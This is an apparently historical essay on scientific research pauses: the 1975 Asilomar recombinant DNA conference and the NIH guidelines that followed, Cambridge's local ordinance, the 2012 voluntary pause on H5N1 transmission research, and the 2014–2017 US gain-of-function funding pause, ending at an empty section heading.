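The international meeting opened on 24 February 1975. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, count 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from other countries and 21 journalists. Most of the scientists were doing or considering recombinant DNA experiments, or had expertise relevant to the hazards. The organisers invited individuals and did not ask governments or agencies to send official delegates. The journalists could attend if they published nothing until the meeting ended.

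Three working groups were to draft proposals, one on plasmids and phages, one on animal viruses, and one on DNA from animals and other higher organisms. Baltimore told the opening session that if the participants could not agree, they had nobody else to turn to.

On the second day the plasmid group presented a long and cautious report that sorted experiments into many classes. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate in genetics, feared that its recommendations would become law. Anderson asked members of the group to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that could cause an epidemic, and they sheepishly admitted they had too little experience. Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, called for an end to the moratorium without such detailed restrictions. Singer asked him what had changed in six months.

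That afternoon Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, led a session on what the participants called biological containment. Until then they had mostly discussed physical containment, meaning equipment and buildings that keep organisms in. Brenner also wanted them to create bacteria, plasmids and phages too weak to survive if they got out. Some of the phage specialists worked late and by morning had a design on paper for a safer phage.

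The virus group had misunderstood its schedule and written its draft the night before the conference. It thought most experiments could proceed under the National Cancer Institute's existing rules for tumour viruses of moderate risk. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist who worked with SV40 hybrids, disagreed and submitted a minority report because he wanted the experiments to wait for safer carriers. A day later the whole group agreed to require both physical and biological containment when researchers put the DNA of viruses or higher organisms into bacteria.

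The group on higher organisms had the hardest problem. An animal gene might cause a bacterium to make a poison, help it to cause disease or live in new places, or infect a plant or animal. The group could not estimate how likely these outcomes were, because finding out would have required the experiments they were considering restricting. They put "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers clone random pieces of an entire genome, in the highest class of hazard. This dismayed scientists who wanted to do such experiments, because almost no laboratories were secure enough.

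### The lawyers and the final vote

On the third evening a panel of lawyers addressed the scientists. Alexander Capron of the University of Pennsylvania told them that some regulation was necessary and that the public would insist on a say, through government and the law. Roger Dworkin of Indiana University then explained that if an experiment hurt someone, a court could hold a scientist liable for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, a court can order even someone who was careful to pay compensation. Dworkin also discussed compensation for injured laboratory workers and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with final authority over recombinant DNA research.

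Berg later said that the lawyers had "put the fear of God into the audience". Fredrickson writes that the talks made the scientists more determined to unite and finish the job themselves. The organisers had always planned to present a statement on the last morning, but the lawyers probably made the participants readier to accept one.

The organisers spent the night writing the statement. In the morning Brenner proposed a test vote on ending the pause and letting work proceed with appropriate safeguards, and the participants agreed overwhelmingly. They then argued over details until lunch, when Berg called for a vote on the whole provisional statement. Only four or five people opposed it, including Watson, Lederberg and Cohen.

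The support was less solid than the vote count indicated. Cohen protested that he could not vote for something without seeing its wording. Anderson, who remained scathing about the conference, voted in favour because he had not had time to consider all the issues and so could not completely oppose it. Nevertheless, the new NIH advisory committee met the next day and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories in the United States. The organisers revised the statement in response to the debate and written comments, and published it in June.

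### Matching containment to risk

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the principles that scientists should make containment an essential part of an experiment's design and match its strength to the estimated risk as closely as possible. It defined four levels of containment, each including the laboratory precautions of the levels above it in the table.

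| Estimated risk | Laboratory precautions | Bacteria and carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | No eating, drinking or smoking; laboratory coats; prompt disinfection | No special requirement |
| Low | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth; staff-only access; safety cabinets for work that makes fine droplets | Existing ones allowed; safer ones to replace them when available |
| Moderate | Gloves; transfers in safety cabinets; filtered vacuum lines; air pressure kept low so that air flows inwards | Must be much less able to multiply outside the laboratory |
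| High | Airlocks; changes of clothing; showers; treatment of exhaust air and waste | Must have passed rigorous tests showing that their growth can be confined to the laboratory |

The two kinds of containment back each other up. If a careless worker defeats an airlock, bacteria that cannot live outside the laboratory will probably die anyway. Berg and colleagues expected weakened hosts to make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude", and they allowed for looser physical precautions as those hosts improved. They warned that researchers must test weakened organisms rigorously before relying on them.

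Under this scheme, the rules for animal viruses would have applied to Mertz's original experiment, which was to put SV40 DNA into E. coli. If she had used the virus's entire DNA, including the part that makes cells cancerous, she would have needed a moderate-risk laboratory, along with bacteria and a carrier shown to grow poorly outside it. The K-12 bacteria and plasmid of 1971 would probably not have qualified, so she would have had to wait for special strains, which were still under development in 1975.

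If a researcher had first purified one piece of the DNA, worked out what it contained and shown that it did not make cells cancerous, she could have used an existing carrier in a moderate-risk laboratory immediately. She could then have moved to a low-risk laboratory once safer bacteria and carriers were available. The scheme gave researchers a reason to learn more about the DNA before they cloned it.

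Cloning Morrow's frog DNA required only a low-risk laboratory and the safest bacteria and carrier available. Cloning DNA from birds and mammals, and especially from humans and other primates, required a moderate-risk laboratory and weakened bacteria, because the organisers thought this DNA more likely to contain hidden viruses that could harm people. In this respect the rules were stricter than the moratorium, under which a biologist in January 1975 had only to think carefully before cloning animal DNA, such as random pieces of mouse DNA.

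The conference ended the pause for most experiments but extended it for the ones that worried people most. Scientists were not to clone DNA from highly dangerous disease organisms, clone any DNA containing toxin genes, or grow more than ten litres of bacteria carrying recombinant DNA that could make harmful products.

The risk levels were educated guesses. Berg and colleagues called them interim assignments and proposed annual meetings to raise or lower them as evidence came in. They also wanted research on whether laboratory bacteria could survive outside the laboratory and whether added DNA would help or hinder them. Anderson and another British scientist had already presented evidence at the conference that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria, but participants had little time to consider it.

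### Subjects left off the agenda

Baltimore announced at the start that the conference would not discuss the genetic engineering of people or the military use of the new techniques. According to Yi, Baltimore thought the ethical and political questions would get in the way of the technical ones. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, who had taught Mertz's class on genetic engineering, but decided not to after he proposed to talk about eugenics and who should control the direction of research.

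Excluding these subjects made agreement easier. It also left scientists to decide how much risk the public should bear. Capron told them that "this group is not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio of experiments" because that was a decision for society. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, made a similar objection in an open letter and asked for the moratorium to continue until the public could take part. Participants received copies of the letter on the third day but did not formally discuss it.

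The participants also did not discuss how anyone would check that laboratories followed the rules. The provisional statement had a section on this, but they never reached it, and the organisers left it out of the published version. The organisers sent the Academy an outline of a possible monitoring system instead.

Patents were not on the programme either. In November 1974, during the pause, Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method. This broke no promise, because the two men had agreed to defer experiments, not commercial plans. But two weeks before the conference, a Stanford official acknowledged in a memo that other scientists might wonder about the university's motives, since its researchers were telling everyone else to go slow. Morrow had already written to Berg about the application, and Berg worried that publicity would derail the discussion of safety. Robert Helling,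 who had worked on the first cloning experiments and thought he and several others deserved credit as inventors, asked Cohen about the patent at Asilomar, but Cohen refused to talk about it.

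## From scientists' guidelines to public rules, 1975–1990s

The Asilomar statement had no legal force, and the NIH had to turn it into working rules. Berg's letter had appeared on 26 July 1974, by Yi's account, and the conference met seven months later. The NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976, sixteen months after the conference. In the meantime, the interim rules from Asilomar applied.

### The NIH guidelines

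The agency's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, made up mainly of biomedical researchers, finished draft guidelines in December 1975. Fredrickson, the new NIH director, held a public meeting on them in February 1976, with advisers from law, ethics and consumer affairs as well as science. The final guidelines kept the Asilomar scheme and named its four levels of physical containment P1 to P4, with P4 the strictest.

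Fredrickson wanted guidelines rather than legally binding regulations. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* explains that he thought scientists would accept guidelines more readily and the NIH could revise them more easily as the science changed. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that an agency should not regulate research it also paid for. The environmental group Friends of the Earth sued to make research wait for a full environmental impact statement, but Fredrickson issued the guidelines without one. The NIH completed the statement in October 1977.

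The guidelines bound scientists who took NIH money, because the agency could withdraw it. President Ford also set up a committee of federal agencies so that other departments funding the research would apply the same rules. Sources disagree about whether companies had to comply. The National Library of Medicine states that the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies compelled the few private laboratories in the field to do so. But Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a history of the rules around Boston, writes that the guidelines did not constrain companies, and in 1977 *Time* still described industry laboratories as unregulated. Agencies may have had power over particular products, but members of Congress wrote bills to cover private laboratories, which suggests that existing powers were not enough.

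Canada and several western European countries agreed to follow the NIH guidelines. Some European governments later went further. Fredrickson reports that by 1990 Britain's Health and Safety Executive had statutory authority over recombinant DNA work. The European Community was also preparing directives that would require every member state to pass laws on the use and release of genetically modified organisms. In the United States the guidelines remained mainly a condition of funding, except where local governments made them law.

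### Cambridge holds its own inquiry

Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, was the first American city to pass such a law. The NIH rules had helped start the dispute there, because they required special laboratories for riskier experiments and Harvard needed to build one. In February 1976 the university placed a classified advertisement in a local newspaper to announce a public meeting about the construction, but the notice didn't mention recombinant DNA. Several Harvard biologists thought a P3 laboratory in the middle of a city was unsafe. In June a weekly paper, the *Boston Phoenix*, put their objections on its cover, and a secretary showed the article to the mayor, Alfred Vellucci.

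Vellucci had been fighting Harvard for years and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. Scheffler recounts that he also had a personal reason to worry about workplace hazards, because he suspected that his father had died of a disease caught on the job in Cambridge. He asked why scientists should do this research in one of the country's most densely populated cities when they could use a remote P4 laboratory. The council opened hearings on the day the NIH released its guidelines and voted two weeks later for a three-month moratorium.

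Scheffler writes that the moratorium covered all recombinant DNA work in the city, while Time reported that Harvard and MIT had agreed, at the council's request, to stop P3 research. If Time was right, this pause was also voluntary, but the universities knew the council could probably impose one under its public health powers.

The council also created the Cambridge Experimental Review Board to advise it. Its eight members were residents, including a nun, an engineer, a former mayor and Sheldon Krimsky, a sociologist at Tufts University who later wrote a history of the controversy. They visited laboratories, heard more than 100 hours of testimony, and staged a debate between Baltimore and George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed the research.

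In January 1977 the board recommended allowing the work with some precautions beyond those of the NIH, including health monitoring for laboratory staff. In February the council passed an ordinance that banned P4 research, required everyone to follow the NIH guidelines, and set up a city committee to oversee the universities' safety committees. By then the work had stopped for about seven months instead of the planned three.

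*Time* judged the new rules only slightly stricter than the national ones, but the difference annoyed scientists in Cambridge. David Baltimore complained to MIT that the city prohibited experiments the NIH allowed, and Harvard biologists had to borrow laboratory space elsewhere until their own was ready.

Outsiders who spent months on the evidence had therefore reached nearly the same conclusions about safety as the scientists at Asilomar. They had also limited their inquiry in much the same way. In its report, the board described the philosophical issues raised by genetic engineering as beyond its remit, but it insisted that the "inner circles of the scientific establishment" should not settle the balance of risks and benefits alone.

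### Did the rules attract biotechnology companies?

Cambridge now has one of the world's densest concentrations of biotechnology companies. An essay in the Observer (2026) argues that they settled there because they knew what the rules were. Feldman and Lowe (2008) similarly argue in *Consensus from Controversy* that the city's biosafety ordinance, the most restrictive in the country, unexpectedly created a good environment for business and anchored the industry.

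The best evidence comes from company records that Scheffler examined. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist who helped found the biotechnology company Biogen, at first avoided the Cambridge rules by doing important cloning experiments at Porton Down, a British biological warfare laboratory. When Biogen looked for an American site in 1980, its scientific advisers wanted to be close to Harvard or MIT, which in practice meant Cambridge. A Swiss executive acknowledged that the city had stricter rules than other places, but he preferred it to the neighbouring towns because it had already been through its fight over recombinant DNA and nobody knew what the other towns would do.

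Biogen even helped restore the rules, which the city had accidentally repealed in 1978. The company worked with officials on a replacement that covered manufacturing as well as research. It accepted health monitoring, inspections and fees, but not a full annual review of its permit, because it did not want to spend millions of dollars on a plant that the city might close. The council passed the new ordinance in April 1981 by eight votes to one, with Vellucci against. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* reported that companies would have to share the cost of enforcement.

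A second company, the Genetics Institute, first tried two cities without rules. In Somerville, next to Cambridge, about 200 residents came to a meeting on its plans, and the city refused it a permit and considered a complete ban. The company then opened a laboratory in Boston, where neighbours' protests led to a new ordinance, and moved to Cambridge in 1982.

In California, by contrast, Genentech chose South San Francisco partly because it feared regulation elsewhere, and Cetus put its recombinant DNA laboratories in Emeryville for a similar reason. When Emeryville also passed rules, Cetus stayed and hoped nobody would enforce them. The industry grew quickly in California, so it did not need strict local rules to succeed.

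The universities attracted companies to the area, and settled rules helped Cambridge win them from neighbouring cities, where residents were just as worried but companies could not predict what officials would do. The *Observer*'s claim that regulation built the industry is therefore too strong. The rules became more useful to companies later, when banks and landlords began asking for proof that the city had approved a laboratory. From the early 1990s the state's biotechnology trade association encouraged other towns to copy the Cambridge ordinance, and by 2024 ninety communities around Boston had rules of their own.

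### Why Congress passed no law

Fredrickson's staff drafted the first federal bill, which would have replaced local rules with temporary national ones. Members of Congress soon proposed going much further. Representative Richard Ottinger wanted fines of up to $50,000 and prison for breaking the NIH guidelines. Senator Edward Kennedy proposed an eleven-member national commission, most of them nonscientists, to license laboratories. The National Library of Medicine counts at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979, and Distillations counts sixteen by 1978.

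Many scientists who had supported the pause fought these bills. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, a 1977 article hostile to regulation, reports that 137 participants in that June's Gordon Conference signed a letter to Congress against Kennedy's bill. The 1973 conference had produced the first public warning about recombinant DNA. Norton Zinder, who had signed Berg's letter, lobbied against a restrictive bill in New York, and the governor vetoed it that summer.

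New evidence supported the scientists. In April 1977 Roy Curtiss, who had wanted stricter limits in 1974, wrote to the NIH with reasons to loosen the guidelines. Later that year, specialists meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that *E. coli* K-12 was very unlikely to become a dangerous gut bacterium.

In February 1978, Berg drafted a revision of his 1974 letter that mentioned more than 250 recombinant DNA studies with no sign of harm to people or the environment. This was weaker evidence than the work on K-12. If each of 250 studies had carried an independent 1% chance of causing a noticeable accident, the chance of seeing none would have been 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8%. With a risk of 0.1% per study, it would have been about 78%. A clean record could therefore rule out common accidents but not rare disasters. Most of the researchers had also worked under containment, so their record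 showed little about how safe the experiments would be without it.

Berg never published the letter, because the bills were already failing. Kennedy had postponed action in September 1977 and eventually withdrew support for his own bill after strong opposition from scientists. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) also attributes the failure partly to a feud in the House of Representatives between the chairmen of the committee handling the bill and its subcommittee. Members of Congress also disagreed about what the law should do. Some wanted strong penalties, some trusted scientists to regulate themselves, and some wanted to leave the matter to local governments. Nobody can say which of these obstacles was decisive. The effects of lobbying and evidence are especially hard to separate because the scientists used the evidence to lobby.

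### How the NIH loosened its rules

The NIH did not substantially relax the containment requirements until the end of 1978, at least a year after the Falmouth meeting. The revised guidelines took effect in January 1979. They reduced the precautions required for many experiments with *E. coli*, set out a procedure for further changes, and made researchers' institutions responsible for enforcement.

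In 1978 Joseph Califano, the health secretary, asked the NIH to add members who were not scientists to its advisory committee and to let one of them lead it. Fredrickson worried that they would not understand the subject well enough. He later decided that they had calmed the political dispute, particularly under their chairman, the former congressman Ray Thornton.

By January 1980 the NIH was funding more than 1,000 recombinant DNA projects, and that month it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern. Distillations reports that the guidelines became optional in 1981, before the NIH dropped most of what remained. That seems to overstate the change, because Fredrickson wrote ten years later that the guidelines still governed research and contained parts of the Asilomar agreement. By February 1990 the advisory committee's work had moved from bacteria escaping the laboratory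 to genes that doctors inserted into people. That month it was considering whether to extend an experiment that put a marker gene into cancer patients.

These revisions make Fredrickson's preference for guidelines look sensible, since Congress might have taken much longer to amend a law that listed the precautions for each experiment. But laws can also be flexible. A 1993 version of the Cambridge ordinance, reproduced in the Cambridge Public Health Department's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance Cambridge MA* (2022), adopts changes to the NIH guidelines automatically unless the city's health commissioner acts within sixty days. If the NIH abolishes the guidelines, the last version stays in force in Cambridge.

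### Regret and pride among the scientists

Watson had decided even before the Asilomar conference that he was a "jackass" for signing Berg's letter. By 1977 he called the moratorium a silly emotional response and a tactical mistake. He compared it to the rush in the early 1960s to build fallout shelters for a nuclear war that never came. In his view, scientists had frightened the public about an imaginary danger and brought politicians into their laboratories.

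Berg came close to agreeing at the time. He told a senator that the experience had become "nightmarish and disastrous". In March 1977 a television interviewer asked whether he would do the same again, and he said he did not know. He became prouder of it with age. Baltimore told Distillations that things would have been much worse if the scientists had not acted.

The argument for Baltimore's view is that the scientists spoke up before anyone was hurt and accepted strict rules before they knew how great the risk was. By the time they said the danger was smaller than they had feared, they had already shown they would restrict their own work. When Curtiss argued for looser rules in 1977, for example, he had a credibility that Watson lacked. The NIH could also relax the rules in steps because the Asilomar organisers had asked for regular revision from the start.

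It is harder to show that the pause earned the public's trust. Hearings, lawsuits and more than a dozen bills followed within three years of Asilomar, although *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) notes that people remember the meeting as the occasion when scientists secured that trust by governing themselves. By 1982 the mood in Cambridge had changed, and no residents came to oppose Biogen's application for a larger plant. But the city had by then held its own inquiry and passed its own law, and the company was promising jobs and taxes.

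### The critics' case

Susan Wright, a historian of science, argues that the agenda at Asilomar was deliberately narrow. In a statement in Biosafety Now's *spineless again*, she calls the conference inherently political. She argues that the NIH had already decided to develop voluntary safety rules and that the conference was meant to support that decision, so the organisers had to leave out the technique's military, industrial and medical uses. Botelho (2019), in *The Insights of Radical Science in the CRISPR Gene-Editing Era*, notes that scholars of science and society have long criticised the conference as insular self-regulation.

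On this view, scientists defined the problem as accidents in laboratories, which made them the obvious people to solve it. When Congress considered a law, they already had guidelines to show it. Cobb (2025) writes in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that participants accepted the Asilomar rules because they feared harsher federal ones. The lack of a law mattered more as companies took up the technique. Krimsky warned Cambridge officials in 1980 that no federal regulation restrained commercial users. Scheffler estimates that companies soon accounted for at least 95% of recombinant DNA use around Boston.

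The critics are right about the agenda and the gap in the law, but only partly right that the scientists headed off a law. The scientists lobbied against the bills, but Fredrickson's staff had drafted one of them, and Congress had its own reasons for failing to agree. The Cambridge board also complicates the critics' case, because its citizen members had real influence over the outcome, yet kept to the question of safety and adopted most of the scientists' answers. However, Krimsky and the other members changed who made the decision and added a legal obligation that the NIH guidelines lacked.

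### Weapons

Weapons are the strongest example of what the organisers left out. Just before the conference, the working group on plasmids wrote that military use was perhaps the greatest danger of altering microbes and called for a treaty to prohibit it. Baltimore took the subject off the agenda while acknowledging that the technique might be extremely powerful for biological warfare. Cobb (2025) reports in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that Wright, listening to tapes of the last session, heard some participants repeatedly try to add a statement that nobody should do certain experiments under any circumstances. Berg and Baltimore resisted, and Berg then offered a milder sentence about experiments too dangerous for the containment "available today".

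Baltimore later explained that the scientists had believed, somewhat naively, in a treaty that everyone respected, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 (Jacobsen, 2026, *Read an excerpt from Annie Jacobsen's Biological War*). This explanation does not fit easily with the records from 1975. Cobb found that shortly after Asilomar, Baltimore remarked at a meeting that a treaty on biological warfare would be a good idea, and that an official from the US arms control agency telephoned to tell him the convention already covered new weapons. The organisers then asked the agency specifically about recombinant DNA. In 1980 the convention's member countries agreed that it prohibited weapons made with the technique.

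The Soviet Union had signed the convention but was secretly violating it. According to the National Defense University's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Soviet government decided to build a large weapons programme around the new biotechnologies and tried to create altered bacteria and viruses. This work began before the Asilomar conference, and Cobb writes that members of the Soviet delegation there were involved in it.

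The pause did nothing to stop this programme, and a longer discussion at Asilomar probably would not have stopped it either. A government willing to violate a treaty would not have given up its weapons because of a conference statement. But the organisers could not have known that discussion would be useless, and an open debate might have led other governments to ask sooner how to check compliance with the convention.

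### What the pause itself changed

Watson and Baltimore disagreed about what would have happened if the scientists had kept quiet, and the evidence does not settle the question. Watson could point out that alarm spread after journalists reported on Asilomar, and that opponents quoted the scientists' own warnings. But the method was spreading fast, and some biologists at Harvard and MIT were worried enough to object in public. A dispute like the one in Cambridge could easily have started without Berg's letter. The city would then have had no national guidelines to adopt, and a ban would have been more likely.

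Other countries are of little use as a comparison, because their scientists and governments had also read the 1974 letter. The United States would probably have written some rules anyway. The National Cancer Institute already had guidelines for tumour viruses, and the Gordon Conference had requested a committee, but no pause, in its 1973 letter. Similar guidelines might have followed if scientists had requested the NIH committee and the conference in 1974 without a moratorium.

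The moratorium probably led scientists to produce those guidelines sooner. The scientists at Asilomar disagreed about almost every detail, and without a pause they could have gone home and continued their experiments. Because of the moratorium, those who wanted to restart the deferred work needed an agreement first.

The pause is not known to have prevented any accident, and the feared epidemics never appeared after it ended. But the conference made laboratories safer. In the early 1970s, biologists often handled viruses on open benches. *The Asilomar Conference* reports that both Berg and the geneticist George Church later considered better physical precautions one of the meeting's most important results. Those precautions also protected people who worked with ordinary germs, so they were worth having even though recombinant DNA turned out to be less dangerous than Berg had feared.

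## The bird flu pause and the US funding pause, 2011–2026

In January 2012 influenza researchers agreed to stop experiments that could make bird flu spread more easily between mammals. They modeled the pause on the 1974 recombinant DNA moratorium and planned it for 60 days, but it lasted a year. In October 2014 the US government began a funding pause that covered more viruses and lasted over three years. After each pause, researchers could resume the work under closer review. In 2026 the government instead barred federal money for experiments it considered too dangerous to do.

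### Two papers on bird flu

H5N1 is an influenza virus that mainly infects birds. People sometimes catch it from poultry but rarely pass it on. *Science and Security*, a 2013 overview from the Federation of American Scientists, counts about 600 human cases since 2003 and a death rate of up to 60% among laboratory-confirmed cases. Virologists did not know whether H5N1 could adapt to spread easily between people. If it did, it might cause a pandemic far deadlier than ordinary flu.

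Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin each altered the bird flu virus until it could spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble those of people. The NIH funded both projects. In 2011 Fouchier submitted a paper to *Science* and Kawaoka submitted one to *Nature*.

That autumn the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert panel that advises the US government on dual-use research, reviewed both papers. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) says the members thought the main result was important for public health because it showed that H5N1 could adapt to mammals. But they feared that someone could use the details to make and release such a virus, so they recommended publishing the papers without those details.

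The advice was not binding, but the government accepted it. On 20 December 2011 it asked both journals to print only the main conclusions, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012). The editors were willing to do so if someone found a way to give the details to scientists who needed them. By spring 2012 nobody had, partly because of legal difficulties.

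On 30 March 2012 the board reversed its advice. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. Kawaoka and Fouchier had by then presented more data at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting and rewritten their papers. The majority now thought that neither paper described a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets, and that nobody could therefore quickly misuse the results. New information about H5N1 in the wild also suggested that the findings could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. The majority worried, too, that other countries would cooperate less on pandemic flu if the United States held back useful results.

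The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's virus did spread through the air, that it seemed as harmful as the original, and that his paper would soon let other people make it. They also expected little benefit in the near future, because wild viruses might evolve differently and health officials had no means of detecting a highly transmissible one before it spread. The vote therefore depended partly on how dangerous Fouchier's virus was, and members who had read the same manuscript disagreed about that.

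The NIH accepted the new advice in April. CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012) reported that the Dutch government was then using export-control law to stop Fouchier from sending the revised paper to *Science*. Both papers appeared in full, Kawaoka's in May and Fouchier's in June.

### A 60-day pause that lasted a year

On 20 January 2012, between the board's two decisions, Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues (2012), in *Pause on avian flu transmission research*, announced a voluntary pause of 60 days. The letter had 39 signatories from North America, Europe and Asia, who agreed not to do two things:

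- research on highly pathogenic H5N1 that would produce viruses more transmissible in mammals;
- experiments with live viruses that had already spread between ferrets.

The pause did not cover other research on H5N1, similar experiments on other viruses, or publication of the two papers.

The signatories said they wanted time to explain the benefits of their work and to let governments decide how to oversee it, but they did not say the experiments had been a mistake. *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012), from CIDRAP, an infectious disease news service at the University of Minnesota, reports that the chair of the NSABB had promoted the pause with Fouchier and Kawaoka. Fouchier acknowledged that the organisers feared the government might itself stop the research, and called it "a pity that it has come to this". This fits Herzog and Parson's point that insiders may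 support a pause they think unnecessary to avoid something worse.

The NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) announced that they would observe the moratorium too, so for laboratories that depended on their money, the moratorium was close to a funding pause from the first day.

Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute that had funded both studies, said the researchers had not wanted an open-ended moratorium and would review the pause after 60 days. Michael Osterholm, a member of the NSABB, welcomed the pause but thought 60 days was too short to work out an international plan. In mid-February the WHO meeting recommended that the pause continue until the authorities had settled the safety and security conditions for further work, and the researchers agreed. The pause no longer had an end date, and its length depended on how quickly governments acted.

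By October the three scientists who had organised the pause wanted to end it. In *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended*, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) argued that some countries had met the conditions and that it was unreasonable to wait for every country to do so. Dutch advisers had decided that the precautions at Fouchier's laboratory were still adequate. Canada required the work to be done in laboratories with the highest level of containment, and the United States had not finished its review.

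On 23 January 2013, forty scientists declared the moratorium over, but said nobody should restart in a country that had not yet decided on its conditions for the research, according to MDedge's *H5N1 flu researchers lift self imposed moratorium* (2013). CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) lists the Netherlands, China and, in principle, the rest of the European Union among the places where work could resume. Japan and the United States had not yet decided, so Kawaoka had to wait. Fouchier also received US money, but told reporters he had other funds and would restart within weeks, according to WGBH's *Scientists put an end to moratorium on bird flu research* (2013).

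No breach of the pause seems to have become public. In May 2013 Hualan Chen, a Chinese virologist who had signed the 2012 letter, published experiments on hybrids of bird flu and human flu, but her group had done them before the pause. As in 1974, few laboratories could do the work. The pause included no system for checking compliance, though inspectors periodically visited the facilities behind the two papers to check safety and security. The influenza researchers were easier to hold to their promise than the scientists of 1974, because they had signed the letter and two of their main funders had joined the pause.

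Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the decision to restart the research "premature and irresponsible". He complained that nobody independent had weighed the risks against the benefits, and that scientists and funders with a stake in the work had dominated the meetings. *Nature*'s editors also regretted the lack of an independent assessment, but thought the year-long pause had led people to examine the claimed benefits more closely. The recombinant DNA scientists had judged the risks of their own work in much the same way, but their meeting at Asilomar had produced detailed safety rules. The influenza researchers held no comparable meeting and left the rules to each government.

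### New US policies during the pause

American officials worked on four measures during the year, but had finished only the first when the pause ended:

- **Dual-use policy.** On 29 March 2012 the government told its agencies to review the research they funded on certain dangerous agents, including H5N1, for possible misuse.
- **Funding rules.** The NIH drafted criteria for deciding which H5N1 experiments it would pay for and discussed them at an international workshop in December. Fauci expected the final version within weeks of the pause's end.
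- **Laboratory precautions.** The NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which had written the 1976 guidelines, proposed extra protections for workers. These included vaccination, working in pairs, and avoiding birds for five days after handling the viruses. It decided against requiring the highest level of containment, because few laboratories in the world had it.
- **Security.** In October the health department asked for comments on whether to put H5N1 on its list of especially dangerous agents, which would have meant registration and staff screening. It had not decided by January.

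The publicity about the papers probably caused the dual-use policy. After years of delay, the government issued it 69 days into the pause, and the NSABB linked it to the urgency of the board's own deliberations on the papers. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* notes that the policy came out one day before the board announced its reversal. Officials may have wanted some oversight in place before the papers appeared.

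The pause may have had more effect on the funding rules and laboratory precautions, because American researchers could not return to work until the government had decided on its conditions. But the NIH could have withheld its money without a letter from scientists, as it did two years later. The effect was even smaller outside the United States. Canada made its decision in the month the pause began, the Dutch advisers kept their existing precautions, and Fouchier and colleagues acknowledged that some governments had chosen not to make new rules.

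### The funding pause, 2014–2017

In 2014 a series of accidents at US government laboratories revived the dispute. The CDC exposed some of its staff to live anthrax and sent another laboratory a mild flu virus contaminated with H5N1. Workers found forgotten vials of live smallpox from the 1950s in a Food and Drug Administration laboratory on the NIH campus. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function research, experiments that give an organism a new or stronger ability. But they showed that even leading laboratories could lose track of dangerous germs.

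In July eighteen scientists and other academics formed the Cambridge Working Group, led by the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch. They asked for a halt to all experiments that could create new pandemic viruses until somebody had measured the risks objectively, and more than 300 people eventually signed their statement. A rival group, Scientists for Science, replied that researchers could do such work safely and that it was essential for understanding disease. Its statement began with 37 signatories, including Kawaoka, and gained over 200. The virologist Ian Lipkin signed both statements.

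The government sided with the first group in October, when it stopped funding experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous. Scientists had chosen the scope of their own pause in 2012 and when to end it, but this time officials made both decisions and extended the scope to two coronaviruses. Laboratories with private or foreign money could still do the experiments.

The funding pause affected 18 projects, but officials soon exempted seven of them. In 2016 the NIH received the independent study of risks and benefits that Ebright and *Nature* had said was missing in 2013. The NSABB then advised the government to concentrate on the small group of experiments that could produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent. The National Academies held public meetings on the question in 2014 and 2016.

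The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a new review framework. The framework required the department to assess the risks, the benefits and whether the researchers could do the work safely before it funded an experiment that might make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous. The funding pause is more likely than the voluntary one to have changed policy. The influenza researchers had resumed without an independent risk study, whereas the government commissioned one and withheld funding until it had a review process. The accidents and the campaign might have led to similar rules without a pause, but officials would have had less reason to finish them. The drawback was a delay of more than three years for the projects that stayed on hold.

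A funding pause also depends on officials recognising which projects it covers. In mid-2016 an NIH committee considered proposed coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* reports that some members raised concerns, but the committee relied on assumptions and let the work proceed without closer checks. U.S. Right to Know is an advocacy group that opposes such research, so its reading of the emails may not be neutral. However, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found a related weakness in the later framework. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that it asked the health department in 2023 to standardise the terms used to pick out projects for review, and that the department had not done so by December 2025.

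### From review to prohibition, 2024–2026

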